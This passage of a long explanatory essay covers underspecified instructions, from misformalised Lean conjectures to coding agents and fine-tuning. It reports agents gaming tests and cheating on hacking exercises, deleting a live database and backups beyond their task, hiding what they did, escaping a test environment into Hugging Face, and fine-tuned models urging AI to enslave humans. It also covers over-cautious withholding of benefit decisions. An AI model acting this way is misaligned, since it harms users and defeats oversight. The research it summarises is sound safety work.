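The proof uses solutions of the form n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. After cancelling, the condition is that the number of ways to choose k things from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that a prime p divides the second number once for every carry when m is added to itself in base p. For m = 5, the second number is 252. 5 is written as 101 in base 2, and adding 101 to itself produces two carries, so 2 divides 252 exactly twice (252 = 2 × 2 × 63).

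A good m therefore produces many carries for every small prime, and none of the k numbers just above m is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. The proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that fail at least one of these conditions. For large M, this count is smaller than the number of values in the range, so at least one m satisfies all of them.

Nobody can ask Erdős whether he intended this question, so we have to rely on the forum's judgement. Tao noticed that the same method allows a gap growing much faster than log n, so the repaired question was still easier than it could have been. Even so, it is a sensible problem with an informative answer, unlike the literal version.

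### The 291 corrected statements

Google DeepMind and several universities maintain a public collection of Lean statements for AI systems to prove. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the collection's 7,559 statements, 1,642 of which are open research problems. The project's contributors have corrected 291 "misformalisations", which are formal statements that don't express the intended mathematics.

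The project sorts these errors into three levels. In a translation error, the source was clear but the person writing the Lean version got it wrong. In an underspecified problem, the source was accurate but relied on something experts take for granted. In a source error, the source itself was wrong.

| Level | Type | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket changes what a limit applies to |
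| Translation | How Lean defines things | 103 | Subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 in Lean's whole numbers |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | The Lean version omits a condition that is in the source |
| Underspecified | Unstated convention | 23 | The source means "for large enough N" but doesn't say so |
| Source | Error in repeating a problem | 15 | A later paper drops the words "at most" |
| Source | Mathematical error | 1 | Problem 728 |

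Translation errors make up 87% of the corrections. Aletheia read the Erdős problems in English, so these errors could not arise there. Writing a problem in Lean forces people to settle its ambiguities, but they can also make mistakes when they translate it.

Many of these mistakes are hard to see because the Lean text looks right. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. Lean gives each polynomial an infinite list of coefficients, all 0 beyond the highest power. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem about all such polynomials would have been true simply because there were none, and any claim that one exists would have been false.

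A short statement can also depend on a long chain of library definitions. Problem 274 is about dividing a group, an algebraic structure such as the integers with addition, into non-overlapping pieces that cover it. The Lean version used the library's definition of "partition", which, for subgroups, only required the pieces to generate the whole group. This is much weaker than covering it. The multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 together generate every integer, because 3 − 2 = 1, but they don't cover the integers, since 1, 5 and 7 are in neither set. A reader who knows group theory but not Lean's library would probably have missed this.

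One question on a list by the mathematician Ben Green concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether there must be a member of each set whose sum is composite, meaning above 1 and not prime. Green was asking about large N, which he left unstated but any number theorist would have assumed. The first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. For N = 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer to that version is no.

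Questions that ask for a value need an extra precaution. If a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, a solver could answer "the smallest number with that property", and the kernel would accept a proof that this is correct. *Formal Conjectures* keeps the answer separate from the proof so that people can see it, but they still have to judge whether it is informative.

### Using proofs to find bad statements

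Google DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the whole collection to try to prove and disprove each statement. If AlphaProof quickly proves or disproves a supposedly open problem, somebody reads the proof to see why. According to *Formal Conjectures*, these results mostly reveal misformalisations.

The method works because many errors are visible in the proof. A missing condition may make a claim false, and the disproof will use the case that the condition was meant to exclude, such as N = 1 in Green's question. If nothing satisfies a definition, general claims about the objects it defines are true, and the proof will be a line or two long. The corrections sometimes also improve the original problem. Attempts to write problem 978 in Lean showed that its wording needed several more conditions, and Bloom regularly updates the website in response to such findings.

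Contributors also write small theorems to test new definitions, for example that a definition of density gives one half for the even numbers. The collection has 2,144 of these tests. They catch a bad definition before anyone uses it in an open problem, if somebody thinks of the right test.

An error that leaves the problem just as hard does not lead to a quick proof or disproof. The project's own audit of a fixed set of 100 statements found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as difficult as the originals. Four could not be proved as written, yet AlphaProof disproved none of the statements in its test runs on the set. Only three weakened the intended claim, which is the dangerous kind of error because a solver could get credit for an easier problem. The 14% error rate is a minimum, and it may not apply to open problems, since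 half the set consisted of tests, textbook exercises and similar material.

AI systems now do some of this checking. For each of the 200 Lean statements in the *OpenFrontiers* benchmark, one AI agent compared the statement with its source and another looked for loopholes in the Lean code. After up to two rounds of repair, neither agent found a problem in 139 of the statements, and the problems found in the rest were minor. Yao and colleagues also ran Lean's standard automatic methods on every statement, but these neither proved nor refuted any. Two AI reviewers may share a misunderstanding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the kernel's acceptance of a proof.

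The kernel's check can also fail, but the risk is small compared with that of an error in the statement. Lean has had at least one bug, since fixed, that allowed false proofs. A file can redefine a symbol so that the kernel checks a different statement from the original, and *Formal Conjectures* uses separate tools to detect this.

A formal proof still removes most of the work of checking. A mathematician who trusts the kernel can skip a hundred-page proof and examine only the statement and the definitions behind it. But Feng and colleagues note that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, which limits what a prover can build on. This gap also limits which problems people can state in Lean. About 62% of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* involve number theory, and only 2% involve algebraic geometry, where the definitions are much more complex.

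### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

In the Erdős problems the wording was often at fault. The Navier–Stokes problem has a careful official statement, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, and a dispute over what it ought to ask is still possible. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (a measure of internal friction), and f is an outside force such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second term on the left describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion, while the viscosity term spreads it out. A second equation makes the fluid incompressible. The problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

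The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four alternatives. IMOW's *The Navier Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2023) sets out two of them. Alternative A says that with no outside force, every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever. Alternative C says that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, no solution stays smooth forever. Alternatives B and D are the corresponding claims for flows that repeat in space.

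A and C sound like opposites, but they aren't, because C allows a force and A doesn't. Both could be true. A much simpler equation shows how:

dx/dt = x² − x + f

If x starts at or above 0 but below 1 and f = 0, x² is never larger than x, so x never grows. With a constant force of f = 1, the right-hand side is always at least 3/4, so x keeps growing and the x² term eventually dominates. Starting from 0, x becomes infinite after about 2.4 units of time, even though the force never exceeds 1.

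In September 2026 OpenAI proved alternatives C and D. OpenAI reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. In the solution, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets off a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

The word "smooth" in alternative C of Fefferman's statement rules out easy answers, as the upper bound does in problem 728. Without it, anyone could write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and read off the force that would produce it. That force would normally become infinite too, so OpenAI's proof had to make the huge terms in the equation cancel precisely enough to keep the leftover force smooth. Earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had produced blow-up with rougher forces, but Quanta Magazine's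 *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that this fell short of the prize conditions.

There is also little reason to doubt the Lean version. OpenAI used the existing statement from *Formal Conjectures* and changed only technical details such as notation, so the people who wrote the statement were not the ones who needed to prove it.

Fefferman told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", which is good evidence that the result answers the question as its author understood it. But mathematicians also care about what a fluid does on its own. Fefferman made a similar point about earlier results in which the fluid touched a wall: the wall may cause a blow-up there, but "without a boundary it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". By the same reasoning, a blow-up without a force is more interesting than one with a force, and IMOW gives this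 as the reason alternative A sets the force to zero.

OpenAI's September proof left open the version of the problem with no outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic resolved that version, with heavy use of AI, by proving that a fluid can blow up without such a force. Tao reported this as a new result that other outlets would obviously cover widely, which suggests that the September proof had not settled everything mathematicians wanted to know.

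OpenAI solved the stated problem, and unlike the literal version of problem 728, it was worth solving. But the official statement allows answers of different strength, and a solver who wants the prize has no reason to prefer the stronger one. The unforced result is stronger because it implies a forced one, since zero is a smooth force, while a forced result doesn't imply an unforced one.

Mathematicians also want proofs they can understand, which no Lean statement requires. By 22 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-checked proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated version "the most horrendous I have ever read". Sothanaphan wrote up problem 728, with a lot of help from ChatGPT, because the Lean proof was hard for people to digest. Tao ranked November's results by how well people had digested them. His top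 result was a new proof for the Euler equations without a force, which Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written for human readers as well as in Lean.

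## Coding agents given incomplete instructions and tests

Most programmers never write a formal statement of what their software should do. They describe the job in ordinary language and often add automated tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. When a programmer gives the job to a coding agent, the description and the tests make up most of the specification.

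A coding agent is a language model connected to a computer's tools. Ji, Zhang and colleagues describe the usual design in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026). The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to an online service, and a surrounding program called the harness carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model stops. Depending on the settings, a person approves every step, only the risky ones, or none.

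Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the number of days in any month and supplies three tests: January 2023 has 31 days, February 2023 has 28 and April 2023 has 30. A function that gives every February 28 days passes all three, though it is wrong in leap years. A function that only stores the three answers also passes. Forgetting leap years is probably an honest mistake, but storing the answers is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, and the agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

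### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Developers propose a change to a shared project as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared whether changes pass the tests with whether they are fit to merge.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent worked without seeing the tests, which came from the original developers, and passed them in 38% of runs. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

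Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so only those four show what the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do the job correctly. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict standards that a script one person runs once doesn't need to meet.

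The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used real maintainers and many more solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 reported problems from open-source projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions, 265 of which had passed, by five models released between 2024 and 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which solutions came from models and which from people.

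The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human solutions, so METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, a model whose solutions they would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted scores were 35 points below. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

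The size of the gap is less certain than METR's margin of error suggests, because that margin leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human solutions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' solutions passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%. The adjusted gap could therefore be anywhere from 16 to 30 points, which is still large.

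The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the reported problem. Tests are supposed to catch the last two, which are faults in how the program works, but not poor code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing solutions failed to fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. The tests seldom rejected valid solutions. The maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found a valid one for only one problem.

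METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after comments. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the quality problems, and much stronger models have come out since.

An agent can also pass the tests by finding an existing solution. In several runs of the 2025 study, the agent found the original developer's solution on GitHub, which hosts the projects, and METR excluded those runs. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for an agent's use of information that the task's designers didn't mean it to have. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that contamination and flaws in the tests now limit SWE-bench Verified as a measure of progress.

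A company's own figures could look better than METR's. Suppose the company orders its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer then double, while the share that the company later reverts stays the same.

Such figures wouldn't contradict METR's results. METR's maintainers judged an agent's unaided first attempt, while developers at a firm can correct an agent's work before anyone merges it. Firms also tend to revert changes that break something, but code that works and is long-winded or badly documented usually stays, and developers have to deal with it later. A steady share of reverts would therefore be good evidence against a large increase in broken code, but weaker evidence about quality. The number of pull requests is a proxy for output, and a firm that orders its staff to double it gives them a reason to split their work into smaller pieces.

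### Deleting "the old one"

Tests give an agent something to check its work against, but much of the work of running software, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, comes with only a sentence or two of instructions. In 2026, a coding agent at the company PocketOS was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it deleted the live database and the backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on them. Ji and colleagues give this as an example of an instruction whose intended limits nobody had enforced.

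Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of such tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the way a real tool behaves. Within a family, the system and the correct action stay the same, and only the wording of the request changes. The requests have four levels of clarity about what the user wants done and four about which object to do it to. The vaguest identify the object with a phrase like "the old one", which fits several objects. The requests also have two levels of potential damage, depending on whether they place the work on a contained system or a shared, live one. This makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 requests in all. The agents ran in isolated test systems, and no person approved their steps.

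A program compared the system's state before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent did only what the user intended, to the right object. It had a wrong target if the agent acted on some other object, and it was over-scoped if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary. A run could have both faults. If the agent did nothing, a language model classified its last message as a question, a refusal or a deferral, such as a plan it never carried out.

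The table gives percentages of all runs. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and the other names are models.

| Configuration | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scoped | Either fault | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode + Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode + Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode + DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
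| Claude Code + Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| Codex + Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

Faults were more common than safe successes in every configuration. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 56% to 68% had at least one fault. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also the most faults, because it acted in 83% of runs and hardly ever asked. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

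Unclear targets did the most harm. When the request named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. When the target was vaguest, only 8.6% were safe successes, and 75.1% hit a wrong target. Unclear intent did less harm, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%.

The 8.6% is slightly less bad than it looks, because if "the old one" fits four branches of a project's code equally well, an agent that picks one will be wrong 75% of the time however capable it is. The real error is acting on such an instruction at all, and the agents seldom avoided it. With the vaguest targets, the most cautious configuration still acted in 36% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 81%.

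The potential damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. They asked more often when the target was unclear, perhaps because "which branch do you mean?" is easy to ask, while a warning that the system is live doesn't suggest an obvious question.

Over-scoped actions were also more common on tasks that changed shared infrastructure, such as the rules that route traffic or set off alerts. They occurred in 60% and 77% of runs on those tasks, compared with 14% to 38% on tasks that changed a single object, such as a file or an issue label.

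These rates do not predict how often agents will cause accidents in real work, where people approve some steps and the agent can learn more about the system. Two of the three models were also small, cheap versions, and stronger models may do better.

### Requirements that prompts leave out

A user who knows which branch to delete can name it, but it's harder to state requirements the user hasn't thought of, such as the documentation standards that METR's reviewers applied. Yang and colleagues found that language models reliably met 41.1% of the requirements a prompt left out. They counted a requirement as guessed if the model met it in at least 98% of its answers when the prompt didn't mention it. The models guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, but 22.9% of those that apply only in some cases.

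Some of these guesses disappeared when the model changed. Across updates of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write skimmable text. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text, because the model already produced it, would have had no warning of the change and probably no test for it.

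Putting more requirements in the prompt made the models less likely to meet each one. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 met each one 79.7% of the time. This drop matters most when an answer has to satisfy every requirement, as a pull request does. If failures were independent, an answer would meet all 19 requirements about 78% of the time at a rate of 98.7% per requirement, but only about 5% of the time at 85.0%. Some of the drop came from requirements that conflicted with each other, but some had no obvious cause.

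Yang and colleagues got better results by stating fewer requirements in the prompt. Their program tried different combinations of requirements and tended to drop those the model met anyway. This raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened prompts by more than 40%, though only one of the three main tasks, explaining code, related to programming. The program also needs an automatic check for every requirement, including those it leaves out of the prompt, so someone must already have thought of them all. Newer models probably handle long lists better, but they still can't follow a requirement that is neither listed nor easy to guess.

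### Fuller instructions, questions and permissions

Naming the exact object is the easiest fix, and on UnderSpecBench it helped more than making the intent clearer. But it only works if the user notices that the request is ambiguous. Someone who has been thinking about one branch all morning may not notice that "the old one" could also mean three others.

An agent that asks before acting doesn't rely on the user to notice a problem. Ji and colleagues recommend a harness with a built-in way to ask the user questions, because Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and only 10.5% under OpenCode. Their table supports this recommendation less than they suggest. Faults stayed at about 32% despite the extra questions, while safe successes fell from 25.3% under OpenCode to 15.5% under Codex. In real use, somebody would answer the questions and some of those runs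 would then succeed, but the model evidently wasn't asking in the cases where it was about to go wrong.

The drawback of asking too often is clearer in a study of a different job. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested AI systems on 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado. The researchers withheld a fact needed for the decision in 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those was that the case needed more investigation. With an ordinary prompt, four systems gave that answer only 15% of the time on average.

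A longer prompt instructed the models to withhold a decision when critical facts were missing. With this prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 90% of the incomplete cases right, up from 30%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68% because it withheld decisions too often. At these rates, the longer prompt produces more errors overall if fewer than about 22% of cases are incomplete. The errors aren't equally serious, since an unnecessary inquiry delays a payment, while a wrong refusal can leave somebody without an income.

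The longer prompt did not lead to this trade-off in every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case, though it still recognised only 44% of the incomplete ones. Afane and colleagues got their best results with a method that uses the same model in separate steps. It first lists the facts that the law requires, then marks each as present or missing, and finally checks the marks and decides whether the gaps matter. This method got 89% of both kinds right, but it worked from the state's official guide to what each kind of claim needs, and few coding requests come with such a guide. For destructive commands, a short list of the action, the object and the system might be enough, but neither study tested that.

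Answering questions also tires people. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, but somebody who clicks "yes" all day is likely to approve a harmful one too.

Narrower permissions limit what an agent can do without relying on its judgement or the user's attention, roughly as an operational design domain limits the conditions in which a self-driving car operates. If the agent at PocketOS had held a password only for the staging environment, it could have misunderstood the task in the same way without reaching the live database. Ji and colleagues suggest having the operating system block or delay dangerous operations, such as mass deletions, until somebody confirms them.

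Permissions are too coarse to prevent every mistake, however. An agent that may delete branches can delete the wrong one, and a task that involves shared systems requires access to them. Someone also has to write the permissions, and they too can be incomplete. Barriers also work only if agents can't get past them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

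For an agent that deletes things, the evidence favours using permissions to keep it away from anything irreplaceable, giving it the exact names of the objects it may change, and having it ask questions only when a name fits more than one object. These measures don't help much with code quality, for which the main safeguard is still a person reading the pull request.

### Cheating and honest misreading

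An agent that deletes the wrong branch because "the old one" was ambiguous has misread the request. An agent that cheats, by contrast, had enough information to tell that people wouldn't accept its method. Clearer wording should prevent misreadings but may not stop cheating.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises where they could cheat by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the system that ran the test. With no instructions about cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. When the prompt listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, the overall rate fell to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. Part of the drop may have come from clearing up a misunderstanding, since an agent told to break into a system might reasonably think that searching the web was allowed. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining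 8.5%, because the prompt had explicitly forbidden those methods.

The most recent cheating rates come from the security company Gray Swan, which began publishing them in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model cheated in fewer than 1% of runs and the worst in more than 60%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Capable agents therefore differ widely in how often they cheat, and developers can evidently make cheating rare. The rates probably overstate how often agents cheat in everyday work, however, because an agent can take a shortcut only if the scenario contains one.

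Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. On UnderSpecBench the same deletion would simply count as a wrong target, but whether it was cheating depends on what the agent had found out about the file before deleting it. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders can't check which actions it counted as cheating.

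METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* tries to distinguish agents that misread a request from agents that knowingly exceeded it. It lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, and scores each for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and for what it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five of the cases had elements of both. Concealment is useful evidence because an agent that has honestly misread a request has no reason to hide what it did.

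The wording of a request can make cheating more likely and also harder to define. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests is accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. One could argue that they had only taken the instruction literally, as with the function that stores three answers about months. That defence is less convincing given a later result, in which most agents who could see a teammate's cheat labelled "rejected" copied it anyway.

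Agents that work in teams can take instructions from each other's work as well as from the request and the tests. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A reviewer who rejects a cheating solution would probably also have to remove it from the shared record.

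## Fine-tuning on a narrow task that changes behaviour elsewhere

Developers often adapt a general language model to one job by fine-tuning it on a few thousand requests, each paired with the reply they want. The loss is normally calculated only on the words of the replies, and the requests serve as context.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere because all its answers depend on the same parameters. If every training example is about programming, a change that brings the model's code closer to the examples can also alter its answers about unrelated subjects, such as boredom or marriage. The examples neither reward nor penalise those other changes. The specification omits what the model should do outside the task, and the developer relies on training to leave that behaviour unchanged.

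### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer change the copy. Their paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, was first released in February 2025 and later published in Nature.

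The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks, which the original model rarely did. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored each answer for harm and for coherence, so that gibberish didn't count. The original model never gave harmful answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband.

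Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned elsewhere, meaning that it behaves against the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned responses rose to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models.

Two comparison models rule out simple explanations. A model fine-tuned on secure code for the same kind of request did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Another model, which had learned to comply with harmful requests, did not offer harmful ideas unprompted across many subjects. The insecure-code model did, yet it typically still refused openly harmful requests, so its misalignment was not just a loss of the tendency to refuse.

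Other narrow datasets have similar effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money fast, the model suggested robbing a bank. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that even harmless training data can have this effect. Their dataset expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

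### The same code for a security class

In their most informative comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests. Users now asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing flawed programs to show students in a secure coding class. Models fine-tuned on this version gave almost no harmful answers to the unrelated questions.

The replies in the two training sets contained the same code, yet only one set made the model suggest hiring hitmen. The reason for writing the code was therefore part of the specification, even though it appeared only in the requests.

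Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by a reply is the important factor. Slipping a flaw into the code of someone who didn't ask for one is hostile, while giving a teacher a flawed example is ordinary help. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the request from that of the reason, because users in the class version both asked for insecure code and explained why. A version in which users asked for insecure code without explaining why would help separate the two.

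In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the stated purpose had not removed the whole effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the class version seven times, and the resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble a teacher's request, with a note about legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the reworded questions, so the wording alone doesn't explain the result. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%.

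### Two rules that fit the same examples

The insecure-code examples fit at least two rules. One is to write insecure code when asked for code, and another is to be a harmful assistant in general. As with other underspecified problems, a held-out test of more programming requests can't distinguish them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how training on insecure code could make a model harmful everywhere. The original model starts with 10,000 points divided among three ways of behaving: 9,980 for a helpful assistant, 15 for an assistant that is harmful everywhere, and 5 for one that is harmful only in code. The helpful assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time, and the other two 90% of the time. Each insecure reply in the training data multiplies each assistant's points by the probability that it would write that reply. After three examples, the assistant that is harmful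 everywhere has about 75% of the remaining points, the one that is harmful only in code has 25%, and the helpful one has less than 0.1%.

More examples of the same kind would not change the three-to-one ratio between the two harmful assistants. Both fit the examples equally well, so the ratio depends on their starting scores. In the class version, where the user asks for the insecure code, the helpful assistant would also write it 90% of the time, so the examples would not change any of the three shares.

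Wang and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for neural networks, although training doesn't literally follow this calculation. Pretraining text contains many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and a model learns to imitate them. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad examples more probable, which reduces the loss. The character's other habits then appear in answers about other subjects.

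Another proposal is that the broad rule is easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, attribute this finding to Soligo and colleagues (2026), who compared the efficiency and stability of the broad and narrow solutions. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the model achieves a low loss, and stable if the loss stays low when something disturbs the model's numbers. The broad solution was both more efficient and more stable.

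Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No version behaved clearly better on other subjects at the same or a lower training loss. This is only weak evidence that a narrow solution is hard to reach, since the schedules may all have led to the same solution.

### Features that track the change

Wang and colleagues looked for internal representations of the malicious characters in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad examples. They then tested each feature by strengthening it in the original model.

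The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any harmful answers appeared in the usual test, so it might serve as an early warning.

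These experiments act on the feature itself, so they are better evidence than a correlation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

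Changing the pretraining text has not prevented the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. It reports that all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, though some had behaved much better beforehand.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that fine-tuning gives a model a generally evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure the distance between each test question and the training requests. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question,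 because the researchers averaged scores in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result.

Li and colleagues also tested whether different datasets change a model in the same internal direction. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is good evidence against a single direction that controls misalignment in the same way after any fine-tuning.

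The comparison with models instructed to act evil is less decisive. On average, the instructed models' harmfulness had little to do with a question's distance from the training data, while the fine-tuned models' harmfulness did depend on it. But in one of the four models, Olmo, the correlation was about as strong for the instructed version (−0.66) as for the fine-tuned one (−0.65). The results count against a complete change of character, but they are compatible with a character that appears more readily in response to some questions than others.

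### Inoculation prompting

If the class version works because it explains the bad code, a developer could add an explanation to any training set. Tan and colleagues developed this idea into inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples before fine-tuning, then removes it afterwards.

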